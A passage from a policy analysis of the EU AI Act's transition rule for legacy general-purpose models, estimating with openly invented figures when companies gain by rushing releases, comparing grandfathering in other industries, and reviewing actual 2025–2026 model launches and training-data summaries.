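F is easy to overstate. A company either pays to comply or risks a fine for not complying, so it cannot count both in full as savings. F should cover only the risk that remains when the company honestly tries to comply, for example the risk that the AI Office finds its risk assessment inadequate. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market as well as fine its provider, so F could also include lost sales.

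### Two invented releases

All the figures in these examples are invented. A company has spent €200 million on a systemic-risk model called Lapwing, which it will sell for 18 months and then withdraw. Compliance would cost €100,000 a month, or €1.8 million in total. That is 0.9% of the investment, towards the upper end of The Future Society's range. The company also estimates a 1% chance of a €20 million fine, so F is €200,000.

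In both examples, the company launches Lapwing on 1 August 2025 instead of the planned date, which was 6 August in the first and 1 November in the second. The transition period had almost 24 months left on the first planned date and 21 months on the second, so in both cases the shorter period is Lapwing's commercial life of 18 months.

A failed launch would cost the company €50 million. Losing five days of testing raises the chance of failure by 0.1 percentage points, and losing three months raises it by 4 points.

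| | Moved by five days | Moved by three months |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs saved (18 × €100,000) | €1.8 million | €1.8 million |
| Expected fines avoided | €0.2 million | €0.2 million |
| Overtime and extra computing | −€0.1 million | −€0.6 million |
| Net sales lost because the model is weaker | None | −€1.4 million |
| Added risk of a failed launch | −€0.05 million | −€2 million |
| Result of rushing | Gain of €1.85 million | Loss of €2 million |

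Legacy status is worth €2 million in both examples, so the results differ because of the cost of getting it. Moving the release three months earlier would break even only if the monthly saving were about €211,000, more than twice the assumed figure. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a launch planned shortly after the cut-off date, but much less plausible for later launches. A regulator looking for rushed releases should expect to find them in the last days or weeks before the cut-off.

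### Companies that release often

The examples treat Lapwing as the company's only model. Most large developers launch several models a year, and the next one after the cut-off date has to comply from its first day. The company must then have a copyright policy, secure computers, a process for reporting incidents and staff who can run the required tests. It could then extend these to Lapwing at little extra cost.

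A model's legacy status still saves its provider the costs specific to that model. The law firm Kennedys points out that a provider has to draw up and maintain technical documentation "for each model". The training summary and the risk assessment are also largely model-specific, although a company can reuse its templates and test programs.

Suppose that €70,000 of Lapwing's monthly €100,000 pays for company-wide systems and €30,000 for Lapwing itself, and that the company releases its next new model three months after Lapwing's planned launch. Legacy status then saves at most three months of company-wide costs (€210,000) and 18 months of Lapwing's own costs (€540,000), for a total of €750,000 instead of €1.8 million. Adding the expected fines brings the benefit to €950,000, so the five-day move gains the company €800,000 and the three-month move loses it more than €3 million.

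A developer that expects to release often therefore has less reason to rush one model out, though some reason remains when the launch is only days away. It can also be tempted to present its later work as updates to that model. If the company keeps training Lapwing through 2026 instead of launching a new model, it can put off the company-wide costs until August 2027 as well.

### Who gains most

A company that has only one model, or launches a new one every two years, saves company-wide costs as well as model-specific ones by releasing early. It may be a start-up for which €2 million is a large share of the annual budget. It also has the most to lose from a bad launch, since it has no other product to fall back on.

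Open-weight publishers, which let anyone download a model's parameters, also gain from releasing early. They usually save little each month because the Act already exempts many of them from most of the paperwork. But an early release costs them little, since they can upload a file without arranging servers, prices or customer support. People may keep downloading the model for years at almost no cost to the publisher, so the saving can last for the whole transition period.

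The largest gains may go to companies whose training data is hard to document. Their relief from retraining and from filling gaps in old records has no end date, and the rule omits it because it counts only benefits up to T. Suppose Lapwing's developer would otherwise have to spend €5 million tracing where its data came from. If legacy status permanently spared it that work, the benefit would rise from €2 million to €7 million, and even the three-month move, which costs €4 million, would pay. The developer would still have to justify the gaps to the AI Office, so it could not be sure of saving the full €5 million.

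Regulators also worry that a company that kept poor records of its training data may have been careless about other parts of development, and the transition rule gives such a company the strongest motive to release quickly.

### What rushing puts at risk

A company can prepare its advertising and contracts while a model is still in training, but it can only test the final version once that version exists. If managers bring a launch forward, the obvious way to save time is therefore to shorten the final tests, which may include adversarial testing of whether the model would help with cyberattacks or weapons.

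Legacy status can make the loss worse. If Lapwing launched on 6 August, the Act would require its provider to evaluate it and reduce the risks. If it launched on 1 August, the provider would have less time to test it and no duty under the Act to make up the missing tests until 2027.

The decision rule also leaves out harm to other people. In the five-day example, the company counted only its own loss of €50 million from a failed launch. Suppose the same failure would cost the public another €2 billion, perhaps because criminals used the model to break into hospital computers. An additional risk of 0.1 percentage points then costs the public an average of €2 million, slightly more than the €1.85 million that the company gains. Liability law could make the company pay for some of this harm, but only if the victims can trace the harm to the model.

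An early launch does not have to weaken testing. The company can pay more evaluators to work at the same time, or limit the first release to a few customers while the tests continue. If the company supplies Lapwing through an API, it can also correct or withdraw the model when a problem turns up. An open-weight publisher cannot recall downloaded copies, so incomplete testing matters more in its case.

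### Waiting or staying out of the EU

A company that is not ready to comply can also launch elsewhere first and release in the EU later. This gives it more time to prepare the documents and finish the tests, but the model will not have legacy status in the EU, and the company loses its European sales in the meantime. If Lapwing would earn a profit of €1 million a month in the EU, a three-month delay costs €3 million, which is more than legacy status was worth.

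Never releasing the model in the EU would save Lapwing's developer the same €2 million in compliance costs and expected fines, or about €111,000 a month. Staying out makes sense only if the developer expects to earn less than that in Europe. It therefore suits companies that have very little European business or fear a much larger expense than compliance, such as a lawsuit over training data. As Andrš warned, a model kept in-house may also still fall under the Act.

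Companies do sometimes hold models back from Europe, though apparently for other reasons. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research institute GovAI, covers 375 releases by four large American developers up to May 2026. The developers delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU. GovAI attributed most of the delays to regulation, mainly data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, although its data end before the Commission could impose fines.

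American policy can also keep a model out of the EU market. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) describes a model that Europeans could not use in June 2026. It also reports that Anthropic had shut down access to other models because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals. A model's absence from the EU market is therefore weak evidence about the effect of EU law.

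### Whether the date would hold

The decision rule treats the cut-off date as certain, but in the summer of 2025 it wasn't. If p is the probability that the date holds, the company should rush only if

p × (m × min(T, L) + F) > C

Releasing Lapwing five days earlier costs €150,000 for a possible benefit of €2 million, so it pays as long as p is above 7.5%. Doubt about the date hardly affects the decision at that cost, but it would matter more if the move were expensive. At €1.5 million, p would have to be above 75%.

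The doubt began with the Commission's delays. DLA Piper (2025) wrote on 4 June that the code of practice, due on 2 May, was late and that timing was a primary reason for calls to pause the Act. On 26 June, CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association for technology companies, asked EU leaders to "stop the clock" and mentioned the general-purpose rules due on 2 August. The heads of more than 30 start-ups then signed a letter calling the Act a "rushed ticking time bomb", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

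The best-known appeal followed on 3 July, in an open letter asking Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for a two-year pause before the main duties began (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). Its 46 signatories (The Star, 2025, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*) wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which develop such models, but most of the others, such as Lufthansa and Carrefour, mainly use AI that others have built. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* also names Alphabet and Meta among the companies that had urged a delay.

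A two-year pause would have removed the reason to release early, because new models would have had no duties until August 2027, when the transition period for legacy models also ends. A company that believed the campaign for a pause would succeed could have kept its October launch without losing anything.

The next day, at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled out both a pause and a "grace period". He said legislators had written the deadlines into the Act, so the Commission had to enforce them. But the Commission was open to discussing when signatories would start following the code of practice, because the code was voluntary.

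Journalists had reason to press Regnier further, because Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had promised a decision on a pause by the end of August if standards and guidelines were not ready. That decision could come up to four weeks after the cut-off date. Regnier did not disown the promise, but said the missing standards mattered mainly for the high-risk rules. A company with a general-purpose model could reasonably conclude that its date was less likely to be postponed than the high-risk one.

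The legislative calendar was better evidence than the refusal that the date would hold. The Commission could not move the date alone, since the European Parliament and the Council would have had to amend the Act within a month. Simmons & Simmons noted on 1 July that the EU had passed urgent changes before, but that the window was "closing rapidly". On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission opposing a delay, according to *Open letter* (2025), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. By then the date would hold unless legislators acted almost at once, so counting on a pause was a considerable risk.

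Requests for a pause continued after the rules began to apply. In September 2025, Commission official Yvo Volman told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2603310073*, a 2026 paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, contains another request for legislators to pause both the general-purpose and the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus left the general-purpose dates unchanged, according to National Law Review.

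Legislators could still extend the transition period beyond 2 August 2027. Doubt about that date has the opposite effect from doubt about the cut-off, because an extension would make legacy status more valuable. Lapwing's developer would not benefit, since it will have withdrawn the model by then. For a model that a provider plans to keep selling into 2028, an extra year would add as much as 12 months of savings, so a company that thought an extension likely in July 2025 had slightly more reason to hurry.

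## What companies did before deadlines in other industries

Lapwing is an invented model, so its figures can show when rushing would benefit a company but not how often companies do it. Regulators in other industries have set cut-off dates for decades, and economists, auditors and courts have recorded how companies responded. The fullest records concern American trucks, power plants and tobacco products. There is less evidence about how European makers of medical devices behaved, but the transition rules they faced closely resemble the AI Act's.

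### Trucks and the 2007 engine standards

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from diesel truck engines by about 90% each, starting with model year 2007. Trucks with older engines never had to meet the new limits. The EPA expected the new equipment to add $3,230 to the price of a large truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs, while manufacturers and analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. Haulage companies had about six years' notice, and some analysts advised them to buy early, which the industry calls a "pre-buy".

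Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, tested whether companies bought trucks early, before the standards took effect. They modeled monthly US sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015, using the oil price, the size of the economy, the year and the season. In the seven months before the standards took effect, by the study's dating, companies bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than these factors could explain, or roughly 31% of the average month's sales of about 14,400. In the seven months afterwards, they bought about 5,200 fewer a month.

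In the journal version, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) put the total at 31,164 trucks (about two months' normal sales). They estimated the environmental damage at up to $118 million over the trucks' lifetimes, or about $3,800 per truck. Early buying can also do some good, because a glut of new trucks lowers freight rates and leads owners to scrap their oldest, dirtiest vehicles sooner.

The timing of the surge is open to doubt. The study dates the change to July 2007, but the trade press put it in January. FleetOwner's *To pre-buy or not* (2005) warned of a surge before a "January 2007 changeover", and *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reported that many buyers had moved purchases from 2007 into 2006. If January is right, most of the study's seven "before" months came after the change. Part of the mismatch may be due to dealers' stock, since they had stocked up on trucks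 with the old technology and could still have been selling them that spring.

The method also partly explains why the surge and slump match so closely. The basic model gives each year its own average, so the unexplained differences within 2007 must add up to zero, and a strong first half forces a weak second half. Oil prices also rose by 66% in 2007, which makes the effect of the standards harder to isolate. Canada could not serve as a comparison because it adopted the same standards at the same time.

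Other estimates vary widely. Smith and Lockridge reported that industry analysts estimated the pre-buy at about 55,000 trucks. NADA, a dealers' association, cites a survey that found 104,077 extra sales in 2005 and 2006, followed by a fall of 149,272 in the next two years. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins criticise several industry analyses for failing to account for oil prices and economic growth. The consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and found some significant effects, but concluded that sales and production figures generally did not support a pre-buy. On balance, sales probably did surge before the 2007 standards, but the increase could be anywhere from about 30,000 to 100,000 trucks.

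Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similar surge around the standards of 1998, 2002 or 2010. They suggest that the 2007 rules cost manufacturers the most and required technology unfamiliar to many haulage companies, so buyers may have doubted that the new trucks would be reliable. But Lam and Bausell (2007) found that production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before the 2002 compliance date.

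The comparison with AI has two main limits. First, truck makers could build more copies of a finished design, and each buyer saved money only on the trucks it bought before the date. An AI developer has to finish a new model, but a single early release covers every later copy. Second, haulage companies hurried because they would otherwise have had to pay for the new equipment, whereas a business that uses Heron saves little by signing up before August 2025. A rush of AI releases would therefore show up as a handful of moved launch dates, far too few for the statistical methods economists used on trucks.

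### Power plants that outlived expectations

Economists call rules that are less strict for older equipment "vintage-differentiated regulation". *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005), a review of the research, concluded that such rules delay the replacement of old equipment, raise the total cost of cutting pollution, and in some cases slow environmental progress.

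America's coal-fired power plants are the standard example. Under the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, large new boilers needed a permit and, in practice, a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites EPA figures showing that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them.

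More than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. Legislators had expected a plant to last about 30 years, so they thought the exemption would gradually stop mattering as old plants closed.

Some of those boilers might have lasted that long anyway. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the same research, estimates the exemption's effect by comparing exempt boilers with those that had to comply. It finds that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a chance of about 1.6% instead of 4%. At those rates, about 62 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running after 30 years, compared with 29 of every 100 others. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or nearly seven weeks of continuous running.

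Exempt boilers are generally older, so the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for other differences. The rules also varied with a boiler's size and use, which helps because some boilers of similar age had different legal status. The estimate of harm is much less stable than the estimates of behaviour. The 2022 version put the damage from extra sulphur dioxide at up to $65 billion a year, while the 2025 article gives a conservative figure of up to $2.5 billion.

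Keeping old plants open does not always increase pollution. Heutel (2010), in *Plant vintages, grandfathering, and environmental policy*, modelled owners' decisions about when to scrap a boiler and simulated stricter standards for new ones. In the simulation, owners invested in fewer new boilers, but emissions did not rise, because the boilers they decided not to add were more often coal-fired than oil- or gas-fired.

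#### When a repair becomes a modification

Because a major modification ended the exemption, owners and regulators argued about what counted as one. In 1988 Wisconsin Electric proposed replacing worn steam drums, air heaters and other machinery at five old units of its Port Washington plant, and called the work routine. The EPA decided the work would extend the plant's life, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why the New Source Review Program Needs Reform*. In the 1990s the agency sued the owners of several old plants over maintenance they had already done. The Cato Institute's *New Source Review* objects that the EPA had raised few concerns at the time.

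The next administration's rule would have counted work as routine if it cost less than 20% of the plant's capital cost. The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposed the change, reported that a court blocked this part of the rule before trial. Three decades after the Wisconsin case, the EPA proposed exempting efficiency upgrades at coal plants from review. Legal Planet's *EPA's Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms* (2019) criticised the plan.

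A change clause can also discourage useful work. In *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) found that when the EPA enforced the clause more strictly, owners spent less on exempt plants at risk of losing their exemption. They found no discernible effect on emissions. Stavins argued in Grist's *Moving beyond vintage-differentiated regulation* that owners had put off maintenance, which made power cuts more likely.

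The AI Act gives Heron's provider far less reason to keep an old product in use than power companies had, because the provider's extra time runs out in 2027. The closest parallel to the power companies' exemption is the Act's relief from retraining, which has no end date. However, power companies held back from improving old plants because doing so risked their exemption. Heron's provider runs no such risk under the Commission's guidelines, and it may prefer improving Heron to starting again.

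### Tobacco filings before March 2011

In June 2009 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to regulate tobacco products for the first time. Manufacturers could keep selling anything that had been on the market on 15 February 2007. They could not rush a product out to meet that date because it had already passed.

But Congress also created a second window. A product that first went on sale after 15 February 2007 but before 22 March 2011 could stay on sale unless the FDA ruled against it, provided the manufacturer filed a report by 22 March 2011. The report had to argue that the product was "substantially equivalent" to an older one, meaning that it had the same characteristics or that any differences raised no new questions of public health. Any later product needed the FDA's approval before it could go on sale.

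GAO's *New Tobacco Products* (2013), an audit for the US Senate, counted 3,165 reports that qualified for this treatment. Manufacturers filed 3,115 of them, or 98%, in the last three weeks before the deadline. FDA (2018) later gave a higher total of nearly 3,600 and said that nearly all of them were filed in the final few days.

The rush helped the manufacturers because the FDA could not keep up. By late June 2013 it had received 3,788 equivalence reports, including those for products not yet on sale, and had decided only six, approving two and refusing four. According to a post for the Yale Journal on Regulation, four and a half years after the deadline the FDA had made 23 decisions on the products already on sale, all of them refusals, and would need at least another 500 years to clear the backlog.

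In 2018 the FDA stopped reviewing about 1,500 of the reports but let the products stay on the market, so their temporary permission in effect became permanent. It judged these products less likely to raise new health questions. In many cases the only change was cigarette paper that met a fire safety standard. The FDA continued to review about 1,000 reports on products that worried it more, which had by then been on sale for at least seven years.

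These figures record when companies filed paperwork, not when they launched products. People often file just before a deadline, and the FDA did not announce its guidance on the reports until 6 January, 75 days before this deadline (FDA 2011). The audit does not show how many products companies hurried into shops during the 21 months between the new law and the deadline. The FDA anticipated false claims and reserved the right to reopen a file if it had reason to believe that the product had not been on sale in time.

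The tobacco case is therefore better evidence about how regulators behave than about when companies release products. Companies that filed a brief report could keep selling a product for years because it stayed on the market until the FDA acted. Providers of legacy models do not need to file anything to get their extra time, but the AI Office may face a similar surge of documents in the summer of 2027.

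### E-cigarettes and the August 2016 date

The FDA published a regulation on 10 May 2016 that extended its rules to e-cigarettes from 8 August, 90 days later (FDA, 2016). The original cut-off protected few, if any, of the e-cigarettes then on the market, because it covered only products from before February 2007. The FDA chose to tolerate products on sale on 8 August 2016 if their manufacturers applied for approval by a later deadline. Newer products needed approval before they could be sold.

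Getting an e-cigarette approved was slow and expensive. Altria and Juul Labs' *Corrected Post-Trial Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2021), a filing in a competition case, puts the cost at about $5 million to $8 million for each version of a product, so a range with ten combinations of flavour and strength could cost $50 million or more. An e-cigarette already on sale in August 2016 was therefore valuable even if it was not very good.

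By 2017 customers were switching to e-cigarettes with replaceable pods, such as Juul, and Altria, which owns the cigarette maker Philip Morris USA, had nothing similar. It could not launch a new design without approval, so its staff searched for pod products that had been on the US market on the cut-off date. Talks with Juul stalled and a competitor bought another candidate. The *Post-Trial Brief of Respondents Altria Group, Inc. and JUUL Labs, Inc* (2021) describes how Altria settled for a Chinese product called Elite, licensed it for $500,000 in October 2017 and began selling it as MarkTen Elite in February 2018.

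This was the reverse of relabelling, because an old product was sold under a new name. The product was also poor, with more than 40% of the pods leaking at times. In its answer to the competition complaint, Altria said it could not make material changes to Elite without waiting for approval. It withdrew the product in October 2018. Altria had a reason to stress these faults, because the government accused it of withdrawing Elite as part of a deal with Juul. The dates and the licence fee are probably more reliable, because they have less bearing on that dispute.

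Other companies may have ignored the date. Reuters found that start-ups and large tobacco companies had launched more than a dozen Juul-like products after August 2016 (Kirkham, 2018, *FDA seeks details on new electronic cigarettes*). In October 2018 the FDA asked 21 manufacturers for evidence that their products had been on sale by the August 2016 date. The letters covered more than 40 products and gave the companies 30 days to show that they had also not modified the products since that date, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *FDA Takes Positive Step to Address Illegal Sales of Kid-Friendly E-Cigarettes*. These requests do not prove that any company broke the rules, but in separate warning letters the FDA told four companies that they were illegally selling products introduced or modified after the date.

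Meanwhile the deadline for applications kept moving:

| Date of change | Deadline for products on sale in August 2016 |
|---|---|
| Original rule | August 2018 |
| May 2017 | November 2018 |
| July 2017 | August 2022 |
| Summer 2019, by court order | May 2020 |
| Spring 2020, because of the pandemic | September 2020 |

A manufacturer that had planned for an August 2022 deadline lost more than two years of preparation time when health organisations won their lawsuit against the FDA, though the pandemic extension restored about four months. By September 2020 the agency had received at least half a million applications, and companies that had applied could keep selling their products during the review.

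The FDA started asking for proof more than two years after the cut-off date, when old sales were presumably harder to check, and the AI Office could face the same problem with an unpublicized sale in July 2025. Altria's search shows that a company without an old product may try to acquire one. A legacy model could be a better purchase than Elite was, because its provider can keep improving it. But a buyer would have to keep its changes within the one-third test unless it became the original provider or acted on its behalf.

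### Medical devices with old certificates

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 replaced older rules under which independent bodies certified devices such as implants. Article 120 lets manufacturers keep selling "legacy devices", which have certificates under the old rules.

The dates have moved several times. The law firm Sidley (2020) wrote that the new regulation would apply from 26 May 2020. It also described a correction that gave four more years to certain devices, including some software, that the regulation moved out of the lowest risk class. The EU later postponed the start by a year, so certificates issued before 26 May 2021 now qualify. According to guidance from MDCG (2024), a group of national regulators chaired by the Commission, manufacturers can sell the highest-risk legacy devices until 31 December 2027 and most others until 31 December 2028. Some devices with certificates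 from early 2020 can therefore stay on sale for more than eight years after the new rules were first due to apply.

In return, manufacturers must keep to the old rules, hold a valid certificate and be actively seeking certification under the new regulation. They also must not make "significant changes" to the device's design or intended purpose. A manufacturer that makes such changes needs full certification before it can sell the device again, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3* (2026) explains.

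The regulators published flowcharts to help manufacturers decide which changes are significant, with a separate chart for each kind of change (Sidley, 2020). A company may limit a device's intended purpose but not extend it. A manufacturer that sells a monitor for adults and children, for example, can stop offering it for children and keep the old status, but it can't start offering it for a new disease. In 2023 the regulators clarified that the guidance covers changes required by other EU laws only if they do not worsen the balance between the device's risks and benefits, according to a summary by the Romanian regulator ANM (2023).

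A manufacturer therefore has a reason to hold back an improved design until it is certified under the new rules. The guidance has no data on how many manufacturers did this, so the case is evidence of an incentive but not of how strongly companies responded. The evidence on early certification has the same limit. The one-year postponement gave manufacturers another year to obtain certificates under the old rules, much as the Digital Omnibus gave makers of high-risk AI systems more time to qualify for an exemption.

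The extensions also reduced the reward for preparing on time, because manufacturers that had paid early for certification under the new regulation had to compete for longer with those that had waited. Companies that remember this may be slower to prepare for later deadlines, including the August 2027 deadline for legacy models.

### Why companies responded differently

| Case | Which products got lighter treatment | What companies did | Quality of the evidence |
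|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | Those with engines from before the 2007 standards | Bought early, then bought less | Several studies, which disagree about the size |
| Power plants | Those that already existed, with no end date | Kept old plants running and disputed what counted as a modification | Good on retirement, mixed on pollution |
| Tobacco | Those on sale by March 2011, after a filing | Filed thousands of reports at the last minute | Official counts of filings but not of launches |
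| E-cigarettes | Those on sale in August 2016 | Acquired an old product or sold products of disputed status | Court filings and regulators' letters |
| Medical devices | Those with certificates from before May 2021 | Had a reason to leave designs unchanged | Rules and guidance only |

Truck buyers rushed when they knew the date well in advance, could get the product in time and expected a sharp rise in cost. Even then, the surge lasted only months, and most other standards produced a weaker one or none. E-cigarette companies had only 90 days between the rule's publication and the cut-off, too little time to develop a product from scratch, so Altria had to look for someone else's. AI developers were somewhere between the two, with about a year's notice of the cut-off, but a company without a nearly finished model in the summer of 2025 was in much the same position as Altria. This fits the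 decision rule for Lapwing, under which rushing is worthwhile mainly for launches already planned for the days or weeks after the date.

Owners kept using old products when the exemption had no fixed end and replacement was expensive. Coal boilers met both conditions. The extra time for legacy AI models has a fixed end, so it is unlikely to have the same effect.

Disputes over whether a product predated a deadline arose where an earlier date was valuable and the proof was in the companies' own records. Both were true of the e-cigarette market, where the regulator also took two years to ask for that proof. A company that already has a legacy AI model has less to gain from a false claim, because the Commission lets it develop that model openly. The incentive is stronger for a company that released its first model just after 2 August 2025 and would need evidence of an earlier sale to claim legacy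 status.

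## What AI developers did around the deadlines

Under the decision rule for Lapwing, a company planning a launch in early August 2025 had the most to gain from bringing it forward. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI launched four well-known models between 1 and 7 August, one before the cut-off date and three after it.

### Launches in the summer of 2025

The dates below come from the developers' own announcements. The last column draws on *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's running list of the EU training summaries that researchers at Trinity College Dublin have found and those they believe are missing.

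| Launch in 2025 | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU training summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), after a spring preview | Reportedly above 10^25 | Due in 2027 |
| 8 July | SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | About 2 × 10^23 | Published early |
| 9 July | Grok 4 (xAI) | Not published | Due in 2027 |
| 11 July | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | About 3 × 10^24 | Due in 2027 |
| **1 August** | **Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google)** | Not published | On neither list |
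| **5 August** | **Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic)** | Not published | Missing |
| **5 August** | **gpt-oss (OpenAI)** | About 4 × 10^24 for the larger model | Missing |
| **7 August** | **GPT-5 (OpenAI)** | Not published | On neither list |
| 26 August | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) | Not published | Missing |
| 2 September | Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | About 6 × 10^24 | Published |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Not published | Missing |

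The compute figures are rough. Those for SmolLM3, Kimi K2 and Apertus come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, and the gpt-oss figure is based on the 2.1 million chip-hours OpenAI reported. The only basis for Gemini 2.5 Pro is Dataconomy's *The EU's sweeping AI law is about to take full effect* (2025), which put the model above the systemic-risk threshold along with OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-3.

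A model's launch date can differ from the date it was placed on the EU market. The open-weight models presumably reached Europe the day they were uploaded, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, counts GPT-5 as an EU release under the new rules. The date for Deep Think is less clear because Google at first offered it only to subscribers to its most expensive plan. Its launch would count as early only if a customer in the EU could use it on 1 August.

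That Friday was the last qualifying day, so Deep Think's release date is the most suspicious in the table. But Google had shown it publicly in May, and it belongs to the Gemini 2.5 line, whose main model was already on sale. If the two share a pre-training run, Deep Think would have been part of a legacy model whenever Google launched it. Likewise, if Claude Opus 4.1 was built from Claude Opus 4, which went on sale in May, Anthropic had nothing to gain by releasing it four days sooner.

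The two OpenAI launches are better evidence. OpenAI could easily have uploaded gpt-oss early because it is an open-weight model, but the company uploaded it on the Tuesday after the deadline. GPT-5 came out two days later, almost exactly on the date Lapwing had planned in the example where it benefited from rushing.

OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving both launch dates unchanged. GPT-5 may not have been ready on 1 August, or the saving may have been too small to matter to a company of its size. OpenAI could also have thought that GPT-5 would count as a version of an older model. Still, if developers had been watching the cut-off date closely, they would probably have moved these two launches.

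### What would count as evidence of rushing

If developers timed releases to beat the deadline, there could be an unusual number of launches just before it and a lull just after. There was no lull in August 2025, and a surge before the date would be hard to detect because there are so few launches.

Suppose leading developers launch an average of one notable model a week and choose their dates independently. Two or more launches would then fall in the same week about 26% of the time, and three or more would do so about 8% of the time, or roughly four weeks a year. A single launch moved from August to the last week of July would therefore not stand out. Over four weeks, with four launches expected, chance would become an unlikely explanation only at eight or nine launches. A surge as large as the estimated 31% for trucks in 2007 would add about one launch.

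Developers also don't choose their release dates independently. Anthropic and OpenAI released three models in three days that August, all after the cut-off, so a wish to beat it can't explain the cluster. Competition can explain it, and could equally produce a cluster in the last week of July. Whoever compiles the table can also change the pattern by including or leaving out a few small models when deciding which ones are "notable".

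Shortened testing would be stronger evidence if outsiders could see it, but the test results wouldn't show why it was shortened. A developer that cut its final tests from six weeks to three may have done so because of the law, a competitor or a conference date. Internal messages could reveal the reason. Altria's search for an old e-cigarette is known in such detail only because the government took the company to court. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool, according to Mätzler, so an employee who saw a launch moved for legal reasons now has somewhere to report it.

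The published complaints about this period concern training summaries rather than release timing. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), Open Future and the AI Accountability Lab accuse developers of withholding or skimping on these summaries, but neither group accuses a company of moving a launch to beat the cut-off date.

There is even less evidence about release timing around California's SB 53. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists 11 December 2025 as the model's EU release date, three weeks before the Californian duties began. As in the hypothetical Condor example, a December launch could have saved OpenAI from having to publish one transparency report in California. However, Google had launched Gemini 3 in November and Mistral had launched its 3-series at the start of December, so OpenAI had a commercial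 reason to release quickly regardless of the law.

### Developers waited for the fines

Developers responded much more visibly to another date, 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. Since August 2025, providers had had to publish a summary of the training data for each new model when they released it. In December 2025, Open Future found no summary in the required form for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's new models. OpenAI and Google had published very brief descriptions of their training data, much as they had for earlier models.

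Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) proposed in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* a method for grading developers' public summaries of training content. The following month, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published summaries.

Developers then published many summaries as the start of fines approached. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's EU launch and three days before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and the model launched on 23 April, although AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) records an earlier version from 26 June. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 were missing,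 not counting models with the 2027 deadline. Its current list has 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

Open Future had suggested that providers were delaying until somebody else published first. Confusion about the form may also have contributed. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that developers had to list the top 10% of the web domains they had crawled, but could not tell whether to calculate the 10% separately for each type of content, such as text or images, or for all content together. This confusion better explains why a summary would be poor than why it would be missing. Hugging Face, a far smaller company than Google, had published detailed summaries by early 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

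This delay also weakened the incentive to launch early for any provider willing to put off its summary until the fines began, because an early launch would not have spared it any work on the summary in that first year. The summary is only one of the duties, and companies may have met the others on time, but outsiders can check only the summary.

### Three model families

The summaries should contain evidence of relabelling, because the official form has a "model dependencies" field where the provider identifies any earlier model that the new one modifies.

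#### OpenAI's GPT-5 line

OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 names that suggest updates to GPT-5 but declared them to the public and the regulator as new models, which is the reverse of relabelling. In the dependencies field, it describes each as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) uses the same words.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 partly on synthetic data from GPT-5, its o-series and its GPT-4 family, and some of those models were on sale before August 2025. OpenAI could have claimed legacy status for GPT-5.2 by arguing that a model trained on older models' outputs belongs to their lifecycle. The Commission has left that question open, and OpenAI did not make the argument in the summary.

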